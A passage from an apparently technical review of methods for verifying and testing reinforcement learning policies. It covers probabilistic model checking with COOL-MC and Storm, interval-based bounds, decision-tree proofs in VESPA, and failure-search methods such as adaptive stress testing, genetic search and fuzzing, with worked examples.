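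## Exact verification and proofs over whole regions

A final test on reserved start states covers only the states that were sampled. Verification methods avoid sampling by either computing the failure probability from a complete model of the environment or proving a statement about every state in a region. They require more information about the environment or the policy than sampling does, and they can handle only much smaller problems.

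### Computing the failure probability of a fixed policy

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool of the same name that applies probabilistic model checking to a trained policy. (Dennis Gross is not the Gros of the DSMC studies.) The tool first builds the induced Markov chain:

1. Take the start state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
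3. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.

It then passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which solves a system of equations. If $x(s)$ is the probability of reaching the goal from state $s$, then $x(s)=1$ at the goal, $x(s)=0$ wherever the goal is out of reach, and everywhere else

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x(s').$$

Gross and colleagues trained a network on Frozen Lake, here a grid of four by four cells numbered 0 to 15, row by row. A move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and to each side of it a third of the time. The network always gets from the start to cell 9, where it chooses "down". It can fall into the water only from cell 6, which lies next to a hole. Filled in with moves that fit these results, the equations for the cells that matter are

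$$
\begin{aligned}
x_9 &= \tfrac13\,(x_9 + x_{10} + x_{13}), & x_{13} &= \tfrac13\,(x_9 + x_{13} + x_{14}),\\
x_{10} &= \tfrac13\,(x_6 + x_9 + x_{14}), & x_{14} &= \tfrac13\,(x_{13} + x_{14} + 1),\\
x_6 &= \tfrac13\,(0 + x_9 + x_{10}). &&
\end{aligned}
$$

The 0 stands for the hole and the 1 for the goal. Slips into cells 2 and 8 count as $x_9$, because the network always returns to cell 9 from there. The solution is $x_9 = 14/17 \approx 0.82$, $x_{10} = 13/17 \approx 0.76$ and $x_6 = 9/17 \approx 0.53$. Gross and colleagues report the same 0.76 for cell 10 and a probability of 0.18 that the network ends up in the water.

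One calculation therefore produces the whole heat map. Storm can return the probability from every state, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out, so the evaluator doesn't need separate runs for each cell or a correction for testing many cells at once. The only error is a small numerical one, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). Rare failures also require no extra computation, whereas ordinary sampling needed about 384 million runs to estimate a failure probability of one in a million to within 10%.

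The number of states limits exact verification. Gross and colleagues tested a game in which the agent avoids two moving obstacles, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On a 10 by 10 grid, the full MDP had 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. The induced chain had nearly as many states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm solved it. Building the chain took 52 minutes and solving it took four. The method also worked on an 11 by 11 grid (1.77 million states), but not on a 12 by 12 grid (2.99 million).

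Some policies shrink the model far more. In a taxi game with 8,576 states, the trained policy could reach only 252. A bigger computer would also raise the limit, and mcsta could handle Barto-big. But DSMC still worked on the refined version of that map, which has almost 150 million states.

### Exact for the model

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a model of intensive-care treatment with 717 states and 25 combinations of drug doses. An auxiliary start state leads to each patient condition with probability proportional to how often patients arrive in it, so one calculation covers the whole start distribution. The best possible policy keeps a patient alive with probability 0.8751 and the worst with 0.633. The trained policy also achieved 0.8751, so its average regret is zero to four decimals. Its training began by imitating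 the optimal policy, which makes this result less surprising.

Gross contrasts these exact probabilities with the statistical estimates usual in this field. But the model's transition probabilities are estimated from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, and solving the equations exactly does not reduce the error in those estimates. The policy also based its doses mostly on the previous fluid dose instead of the patient's condition, and Gross warns that this approach may fail outside the model.

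Interval MDPs offer a partial remedy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's new support for them. The evaluator enters a range for each transition probability and obtains the worst case. If accelerations in the two-move Racetrack example fail between 20% and 30% of the time, the worst-case crash probability is $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. This is slightly above the 0.21 calculated earlier for a 30% slip rate, because the worst case combines a 20% slip rate on the first move with a 30% slip rate on the second.

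### Policies that choose at random

The first version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action of a stochastic policy. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with a positive probability and weight its transitions by that probability.

In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall under falling objects, the collision probability was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled its actions. But the property had no time limit, so even a tiny risk at each step would eventually make a collision certain, as with the car circling on a slippery road. A property with a step limit would have been more informative.

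Including all actions also enlarges the chain. In Crazy Climber, it grew from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the time rose from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes. In a small version of the obstacle game, it grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, while the probability of a collision within 100 steps stayed at 0.84.

COOL-MC uses only the actions the policy outputs, so in principle the network's size does not matter. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same construction with a language model as the policy. But the environment must have a formal model with finitely many states and actions, and the policy must have no memory beyond what the state contains.

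### One bound for every state in a box

A pole's angle can take infinitely many values, so no list of states is complete. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, with an interval for each variable, and calculate one upper limit on the failure probability for all states in a box. Their environments are deterministic except for faults in carrying out the policy's actions. In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. The method works as follows:

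1. Take a box of start states and split it until the network provably picks the same action throughout each piece. This step needs the network's weights, from which the program calculates bounds on the outputs.
2. For each piece and each possible fault, calculate a new box that contains every state the piece can move to.
3. Repeat up to the time limit, and count a box as failed if any part of it touches a failure state.
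4. Work backwards through the boxes, always assuming the worst piece.

With $k$ steps left, the bound for a box $b$ that has not failed is

$$u_k(b) = \max_j \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b, j)\, u_{k-1}(b'),$$

where $j$ runs over the pieces. A failed box has the value 1, and any other box has the value 0 when no steps remain. Bacci and Parker prove that the true failure probability from every state in $b$ is at most $u_k(b)$.

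Suppose the policy never fails from the left half of a box, but fails from the right half if its next action executes twice. The bound for the whole box is 0.2, which is too high for the left half. Splitting the box at the start gives a bound of 0 for the left half and 0.2 for the right. Bacci and Parker refine their results this way, splitting the start boxes that have high bounds.

This upper bound applies to the worst state in a region, whereas sampling estimates an average. In the earlier region, where the policy always fails from 5% of the states, one representative state will probably show no failures and fresh draws will give an estimate near 0.05, but the upper bound must be 1. If the region is split into smaller boxes, the bound stays at 1 for boxes that contain failing states and can drop to 0 for the others. The evaluator then knows that boxes with a bound of 0 contain no failing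 states and that the rest might.

On a pendulum and on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, Bacci and Parker could analyse only seven steps ahead. The pendulum analysis used up to 225,000 boxes and took about 50 minutes. For part of the pendulum's start region, the upper bound on the failure probability was zero, which proves that no failure can happen from there within seven steps. But training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and a policy could still fail after the seventh.

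### A high bound may be a false alarm

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extend the method to policies that choose actions at random. Within one box, the probability of an action can vary from state to state, so the model becomes an interval MDP. They also allow shapes other than boxes, such as octagons.

In their results, the bound depended heavily on the approximation. For a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.63 with boxes and 0 with octagons, which took only three more minutes to compute. The policy's true failure probability was therefore also 0, and the 0.63 came entirely from the coarser shapes. For a policy that keeps a car behind the one in front, the bounds over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. All of these bounds are valid,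 so the evaluator can use the lowest.

Bacci and Parker could check horizons of at most 6 to 20 steps in three hours, for networks with two layers of 32 or 64 units. Longer horizons are hard because each step encloses the previous boxes in slightly larger ones, and the excess grows.

### VESPA: proofs for decision trees

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree picks an action through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the pole leans more than one degree to the right. The thresholds divide a box of states exactly into smaller boxes, each with one action. The verifier begins with all start states at once, splits the boxes at the thresholds, moves each piece one step forward and checks whether any piece has left the safe set. It drops a piece if another piece with the same action contains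 it.

The environments are deterministic, so no probabilities appear. If $S_0$ is the set of start states and $n$ the time limit, the claim to prove is

$$\text{for all } s_0 \in S_0 \text{ and all } t \le n:\quad s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} .$$

A "safe" verdict proves this claim, and the proof accounts for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. An "unsafe" verdict means only that some enlarged box extended outside the safe set, possibly in a part that no real episode can reach.

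On CartPole, König and colleagues picked six trees that balanced the pole for at least 490 of 500 steps on average. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and the proof for one ended after 27 steps. In simulation, they found real failures for two of the trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random start states, so an evaluation with 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed the failures. CartPole's reward counts the steps until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so a poorly chosen reward did not cause these failures.

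The other four trees may or may not be safe. Some proofs ended because the computer ran out of memory, and others may have ended with a false alarm. To look for false alarms, König and colleagues took 21 cases and split the start states behind the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of the 21 cases, every small box got past the step where the violation had appeared, so the violation was a false alarm. On a single step, the boxes were too large by a median of at most 0.02% of their width. But a box that overlaps a threshold even slightly produces an extra piece with the wrong action, and these pieces multiply over dozens of steps.

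### Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples

VESPA also uses failed proofs for retraining. It traces each violating box back through the actions that led to it, ten steps on CartPole. Half of the new training episodes start in the region found this way, and the rest start in ordinary start states. The verifier then checks the retrained tree, which replaces the old one only if the proof reaches at least as far.

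On CartPole, the mean length of the proofs rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. The same loop with ordinary start states reached 85.2. No tree reached 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because memory ran out. Although the proofs got longer, the average return fell from 496 to 423, probably because the new training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return is measured over 500 steps.

The results were better on MountainCar, where a car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. König and colleagues divided the start positions into 16,384 regions and tried to prove for each that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps. Before retraining, they succeeded for 55.7% of the regions on average. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs had produced a policy proven for every region, and the average return had risen from 84 to 92.

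Here the "unsafe" verdicts were mostly right. In a coarser check with 1,024 regions for each of six policies, 2,737 regions had no proof of safety. König and colleagues simulated 1,024 episodes from each of these regions and found a real failure in 98.6% of the regions.

How much the counterexamples helped is less clear, because the loop without them also ended with a full proof in 46 of 60 runs. When runs were paired by policy and random seed, both versions succeeded in 42 pairs, only VESPA succeeded in 11, and only the simpler loop succeeded in four. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to four would occur about 12% of the time. VESPA was faster, though, with 36 full proofs after two rounds compared with 23 for the simpler loop. Much of the improvement evidently came from further training combined with a verifier that rejects bad candidates.

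MountainCar is also an easy case for proofs because it has only two variables, and only the car's position varies at the start, since the car starts at rest. Dividing each of CartPole's four start variables as finely would give $16{,}384^4$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, regions.

A yes-or-no proof of safety is no use on Racetrack, because almost every policy would count as unsafe. If all of a moving car's accelerations fail, it keeps going straight until it hits a wall or the goal, so nearly every drive has some chance of a crash. This is why Bacci and Parker attach probabilities to their boxes.

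### Checking single decisions

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check only one decision at a time. Given a set of inputs and a list of unsafe actions, such a tool either proves that the network never picks an unsafe action or looks for an input where it does. It needs no model of the environment, but someone has to know in advance which actions are unsafe, which can be hard when the harm comes later. In the two-move Racetrack example, the fatal choice was to steer towards a wall that the car would not hit until the next move.

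Some of these tools return the whole set of inputs with unsafe decisions, which is useful for retraining. Computing that set exactly for a small network for aircraft collision avoidance took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for checks over many steps. There are no standard benchmarks yet for comparing such methods.

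Policies with memory are harder still, since the same input can lead to different actions. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is computationally intractable in general to calculate exactly what share of the possible memory contents leads to a bad decision. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates this share:

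1. During training, record which memory contents occur in which states.
2. Train a classifier to recognise memory contents that can really occur in a given state.
3. Draw memory contents at random and keep those the classifier accepts.
4. Count how often the policy then picks the unwanted action.

The stated error is the sum of three parts: the classifier's error rate on held-out data, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last two. If the first part is allowed to be 0.01 and the others 0.02 each, each of the two estimates requires about 10,400 samples for 99.9% confidence overall.

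On an 8 by 8 grid with obstacles, trained policies chose an action that caused a collision for about 13% of the feasible memory contents. The cells where this happened were concentrated near obstacles. An exact method that used the same classifier also found 13% but took over 17 minutes, while RNN-ProVe's sampling took a fraction of a second. On a 16 by 16 grid, the exact method had not finished after 45 minutes. Without the classifier, the estimate on a 4 by 4 grid was 24% instead of 1.4%, because most random memory contents never occur.

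RNN-ProVe's guarantee looks weaker than stated on the largest grid, where the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted only about 13% of the samples. If it is wrong that often on random samples, 13% of the accepted samples could be mistakes, yet the stated error for the whole estimate is 2.61 percentage points. The 13% found on the 8 by 8 grid is also not a failure probability, because RNN-ProVe weights rare and common memory contents equally. To estimate the failure probability, an evaluator can run the policy from the start of an episode, where its memory is empty.

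### Is statistical evidence enough?

König and colleagues argue that "any form of probabilistic safety guarantee is insufficient" for reinforcement learning in safety-critical domains. Their CartPole tree with 12 failures in 100 million starts is a good argument for this view. An evaluator would need about 25 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure, but a fleet that began ten million episodes a day would have roughly one failure a day. A proof also covers every start state in the region, so unlike an estimated failure probability, it remains valid if some start states become more common in use.

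Defenders of sampling reply that proofs are available only for small systems whose inner workings can be inspected. Marzari and Marchesini consider exact worst-case verification infeasible for recurrent policies. However, their hardness result concerns the general problem, and the exact method finished on the smaller grids. Mazouni and colleagues note in their review that verification by abstraction or by intervals requires the network's weights, and a buyer who can only query a policy does not have them. This objection does not apply to COOL-MC, which needs a full model of the environment but only queries the policy.

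A "probabilistic guarantee" can involve two kinds of uncertainty. If an evaluator reports with 95% confidence that a policy's failure probability is below 1%, the remaining 5% is uncertainty about the evaluation, which a proof or an exact calculation removes. The 1% bounds the risk that the policy fails when it runs. On a slippery road, no verification method can remove that risk, and even Storm computes a probability. Read strictly, König and colleagues' demand would rule out every policy for a random environment in which failure is always possible.

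The demand is also severe in a deterministic environment. In a wider test of 21 trees on CartPole, König and colleagues proved none safe for 200 steps and found real failures in 20. They had no proof for the remaining tree, but it did not fail in 100 million random starts, which puts its failure probability below about 3 in 100 million with 95% confidence. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the system starts and how bad a failure is. For most uses, doubts about the simulator would matter more than the missing proof, and a proof would not remove them because it relies on the same equations of motion.

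It makes sense to prove what is computationally feasible and sample the rest. König and colleagues did this for MountainCar, and only 39 of 6,144 regions remained undecided after the proofs and simulated episodes.

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Scale shown | Are failures located? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSMC | Policy's actions, simulator with a choice of start state | Estimate with stated error and confidence | Almost 150 million states | Yes, by start region |
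| COOL-MC with Storm | Policy's actions, full model with finitely many states | Probability up to a small numerical error | 1.8 million states on a laptop | Yes, for every reachable state |
| Boxes and other shapes (Bacci and Parker) | Network weights, equations of motion | Upper limit for every state in a group | 6 to 20 steps, small networks | Partly, as a high limit may be a false alarm |
| VESPA | Decision tree, deterministic equations of motion | Proof for all start states up to a time limit | 200 steps with two variables, about 90 with four | Partly, as "unsafe" may be an artefact |
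| Single-decision tools | Network weights, list of unsafe actions | Proof or estimate for one decision | Small control networks | Yes, with tools that return the whole unsafe set |
| RNN-ProVe | Network's memory, states recorded in training | Estimated share of bad memory contents, dependent on a classifier | 16 by 16 grid for one agent | Yes, by cell |

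## Testing methods that search for failures

Failure search looks for start states or random events that make a policy fail, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. It is enough for an evaluator who only wants to see the policy fail and doesn't need a proof or an estimate. In a few dozen runs, it can find a failure that ordinary sampling would take 100,000 runs to find. But the number of failures it finds is a poor guide to how often the policy fails.

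### A count of failures is not a probability

Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely start cells. Policy D always fails from one of them and never from the others, while policy E fails 5% of the time from every cell. An evaluator tests each policy with 1,000 search runs, half starting in the cell that looks most dangerous (for D, the cell it always fails from) and half in randomly drawn cells.

| Policy | Failure probability | Expected failures in 1,000 ordinary runs | Expected failures in 1,000 search runs |
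|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 1 | about 500 |
| E | 5% | 50 | 50 |

Going by the search runs, D looks ten times worse than E, although it fails only one-fiftieth as often.

Reweighting can correct this, as in importance sampling. The search chose the suspicious cell with probability 0.5005 instead of 0.001, so each failure from it counts as 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002 of a failure. The 500 failures then add up to one failure in 1,000 runs, which is the correct rate for D. Reweighting requires the evaluator to know the probability with which the search chose each start state, and every start state from which the policy can fail must have had some chance of being chosen. If all 1,000 runs had begun in the suspicious cell, they would provide no information about the other 999 cells, however they were weighted.

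### Learned failure predictors

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how far apart the two aims are. If an evaluator knew the failure probability of every start state, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the worst one. Since nobody knows these probabilities, they train a second network to predict them:

1. During training, record each episode's start state, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the policy used, and whether it failed.
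2. Train the second network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many start states from the start distribution and run the finished policy from the one with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat step 3 with new draws until the policy fails.

Records from early in training matter most because the finished policy fails too rarely for a network to learn from its failures alone. The method therefore assumes that the early and finished policies fail in related ways.

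One test used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Finding a failure in the median of five trained policies took 110,000 episodes with random start states and 33 with the predictor. An evaluator who ran 10,000 random episodes of a policy like this would have a 91% chance of seeing no failure. On a simulated driving task, the predictor reduced the median from 1,000 episodes to five. A simpler method, rerunning the start states that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid policy. It found no failures in one humanoid policy because that policy had learned to handle all of those states.

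Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure probabilities. If $f(s)$ is the true failure probability from start state $s$ and $q(s)$ the probability of choosing it, the variance of the reweighted estimate depends on

$$\sum_s \frac{\mu(s)^2 f(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is smallest when $q(s)$ is proportional to $\mu(s)\sqrt{f(s)}$. Of two equally common start states, one that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore get only ten times as many runs. With predictions in place of $f$, estimating the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

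That is a 34-fold saving, compared with a 3,100-fold saving for finding one failure. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. If the predictor underestimates the risk from some dangerous start states, the estimate will often be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures.

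### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for random events that cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines its target as the most likely path to a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E .$$

The search program is itself a reinforcement learner, and the policy under test is part of its environment. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

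1. The search program picks a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the tested policy act.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program turns these into a reward and learns from it.

The program earns a higher reward for more likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that if a run ends without a failure, the program also loses points according to how far the run was from failing. This penalty guides the search before it has found any failure.

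In Racetrack the disturbances are slips. In the earlier four-slip example, a successful search would return those four slips, which have probability 0.0016. In that example this is also the car's crash probability, but in general the probability of one failing sequence is only a lower limit on the probability of failure. If 100 different sequences lead to a crash and each has probability 0.001, the crash probability is 0.1. For continuous disturbances, such as the exact size of a sensor error, the search gives a probability density, which is not even a lower limit.

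The method's best-known application is to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the system's developers. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than its predecessor, and their results contributed to the certification of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. A search using deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than one using tree search, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

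### Boundary states and genetic search

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) presents tests of policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. A program first searches for any route through a level by trying actions one after another, backing up whenever Mario dies, until he reaches the end. Boundary states are the points on the successful route where the program had to back up. Mario can still survive from these points, but a wrong move can make his death certain.

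The program then replays the route up to each boundary state and hands control to the policy for 40 steps, ten times per state. A policy that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of these tests, while one with a larger set of actions failed about 38%. These rates are useful for comparing policies, but they do not show how often Mario dies in an ordinary game, because the tests start from positions chosen because they are dangerous, some of which the policy might never reach in its own games.

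A genetic algorithm instead breeds new test episodes from old ones. STARLA, the method of Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, works as follows:

1. Run the policy from random start states to get a first population of episodes.
2. Score each episode by its reward, by a predicted probability of failure, and by how narrowly the policy preferred its chosen actions over the alternatives.
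3. Create new episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of another at states the network rates alike, or by altering a single step.
4. Keep the most promising episodes and repeat for up to ten generations.
5. Run the resulting episodes in the simulator and discard any that the policy would not follow.

On CartPole, with 5,441 episodes each, STARLA found 2,367 failing episodes on average and random testing found 1,789. On MountainCar, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. These figures leave out the effort of generating the first population. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included it, STARLA's advantage fell from 32% to 25% on CartPole and from 19% to 11% on MountainCar.

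Random testing failed in a third of the CartPole episodes, so finding this policy's failures hardly required a search. STARLA's count may also be too high, because STARLA had help that random testing did not. If the policy departed from a bred episode in step 5, the program gave it the recorded state instead of the real one, and kept the episode if the policy then chose the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the two states were usually very similar and real sensors are noisy.

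### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a common way to test software by feeding a program randomly altered inputs. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) apply it to start states:

1. Draw start states at random and run the policy from each, and again from a slightly shifted copy. The difference in return is the state's sensitivity.
2. Pick a state from this pool, favouring sensitive ones, and alter it slightly.
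3. Run the policy from the altered state and save the state if the policy crashes.
4. Otherwise, add it to the pool if its return was lower than that of the state it came from, or if the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

In 12 hours, this method found an average of 162 crashes among about 3,500 altered start states for a policy in the driving simulator CARLA. Two hours of random sampling had produced one crash.

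In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz program. In one task, it stored the final state of a run instead of its start state, so later tests could begin after the task was over. They rewrote the method, added three tasks to the original four, and gave each method 5,000 tests per task. A simpler version that ignores whether a run is unfamiliar found at least as many failures as the full method on all seven tasks. The full method took more than twice as long on most of them.

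Both versions found more failures than random testing on six tasks. On the seventh, landing a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well, even though failures were rarest there and a search would have been most useful. The landing policy failed from only about 0.5% of start states, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. Because the start states had just two variables, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues could run the policy from four million evenly spaced start states. Some of the failures were close together, which should have helped a fuzzer.

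On two of the other tasks, random testing seemed to find more varied failures, while the fuzzers' failures seemed to fall into a few clusters. The evidence is weak because it comes from two-dimensional pictures of data with up to 406 dimensions. But it fits how fuzzing works, since small changes to a promising start state mostly lead to similar failures. Newer software, including the testing tool presented in *Gimitest* (2026), makes such comparisons easier to repeat, and some of the replication's experiments had already been run with that tool.

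### Importance-driven testing

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a full model of the environment to decide where to query the policy. Let $e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a)$ be the highest probability of staying safe after action $a$ in state $s$, assuming the best possible decisions wherever the evaluator has not yet queried the policy. The importance of a state is the largest difference its decision can make:

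$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'} \big( e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a') \big).$$

If the best action in a state allows a safety probability of 0.99 and the worst allows 0.60, the state has rank 0.39. A state where every action is equally safe, or equally hopeless, has rank 0. The procedure is:

1. Use probabilistic model checking to calculate the highest and lowest possible safety probability from every state.
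2. Mark a state as safe if even its lowest probability meets the requirement, and as unsafe if even its highest does not.
3. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states and fix its answers in the model.
4. Repeat until the highest and lowest probabilities nearly agree.

One policy was trained on a slippery grid with lava and 196 states, always starting from the same state. For this policy, 33 queries were enough to prove 145 states safe and the other 51 unsafe. Querying in random order required querying almost all 196 states on average. A single round of queries proved that a second policy, trained from random start states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

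The method gives a proof, but it needs the same kind of model as COOL-MC. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but they lost the guarantee, because the policy could fail in an untested state. The ranking also doesn't account for how often the policy visits a state, so a state can rank high even if no real episode reaches it.

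### Deciding whether the policy is at fault

A failing test may begin in a state from which no policy could have succeeded. Pranger and colleagues also tested policies for flying a drone between buildings in the wind, with 25,517 states and a required safety probability of 95%. Under the second-strongest wind, random testing found 613 failures, but the policy missed the requirement in only 15 states where a better policy could have met it. With 50,000 queries spread evenly over the states, at most about 30 of the 613 failures would be expected to start in those 15 states. Nearly all the rest were unavoidable or came from chance gusts within the permitted 5% failure probability.

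Researchers in AI planning, the study of computing action sequences that reach a goal, call a state a bug only if the policy could have achieved a better outcome from it. Calculating the best outcome for every test would take as much work as solving the planning problem, and *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) points out that this would defeat the purpose of testing. Planning researchers therefore use test oracles, checks that can prove a state is a bug without finding the best solution.

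One approach is to search directly for a better solution than the policy's. If the policy needs 20 steps from a state and the search finds a way to do it in 15, the state is a bug, even if the best plan takes only 12. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) tries several oracles of this kind. One uses a program that improves existing plans, and another runs the policy from nearby states to see whether a detour through one of them leads to a better result. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) develops oracles that look for better solutions by comparing the policy with a second one.

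A metamorphic oracle compares the policy's results on two related states, one known to be easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) show in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* how to construct such pairs automatically. They found that these oracles ran faster than search-based ones and that using both kinds together worked best. In Racetrack, an easier state could be the same car in the same cell on a map with one wall removed, since any drive that worked with the wall also works without it. If the policy does worse on the easier map, it has made a mistake there.

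On a slippery road, one crash on the easier map could be bad luck, so the comparison has to use failure probabilities. Let $p_\pi$ be the policy's failure probability and $p^*$ the lowest that any policy can achieve. For a state $s$ and an easier state $t$,

$$p^*(t) \le p^*(s) \le p_\pi(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_\pi(t) - p^*(t) \ge p_\pi(t) - p_\pi(s).$$

If the policy fails 10% of the time with the wall and 30% without it, its regret on the easier map is at least 20 percentage points. SMC can estimate both probabilities, so the evaluator gets a lower limit on regret without knowing the best policy. But if the policy drives equally badly on both maps, the limit is zero and the evaluator doesn't notice the mistake.

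### Searching first, then measuring

Searching for failures cannot by itself show how common they are, and a search that finds none does not establish that they are rare. Search results are therefore also a poor measure of the effect of retraining. Pang and colleagues retrained a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks on crashes they had found, and the number of crashes found in a 12-hour search fell from 139 to 29. They describe this as eliminating 79% of crashes, but the failure probability may have fallen by much more or much less. The remaining failures might be harder for the same search to find.

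SMC alone gives valid probabilities but can easily miss rare failures and small weak regions. An evaluator can combine the two as follows:

1. Search for failures and record the start states.
2. If the aim is retraining, use an oracle to pick out the failures that a better policy could have avoided.
3. Group the recorded start states into regions and fix the list of regions.
4. Estimate each region's failure probability with SMC, using new start states drawn from the region and new random events.
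5. Treat all remaining start states as one large region and sample from it too.

The runs in step 4 have to be new because a search picks out start states that did badly by chance as well as those that are bad. Retesting the worst cell on a map requires new runs for the same reason.

Suppose the search points to ten of 1,000 equally likely cells, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion overall. If the evaluator allows 4% for the ten cells, estimating all their failure probabilities to within 0.01 takes about 31,000 runs per cell. The remaining 1% is for the other 990 cells, where 4,603 randomly sampled runs without a failure would show that the average failure probability is below 0.1%. The total is about 315,000 runs, compared with 53 million for estimating every cell's failure probability to within 0.01.

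The sample from the other 990 cells limits what the search can have missed. A single cell from which the policy always fails would alone raise their average failure rate to 1/990, or 0.101%. If none of the 4,603 runs fails, the 0.1% limit on that average just rules out such a cell, but not one from which the policy fails half the time. If a run does fail, the limit no longer holds, and the evaluator can add the cell where that run started to the list and measure it with new runs.
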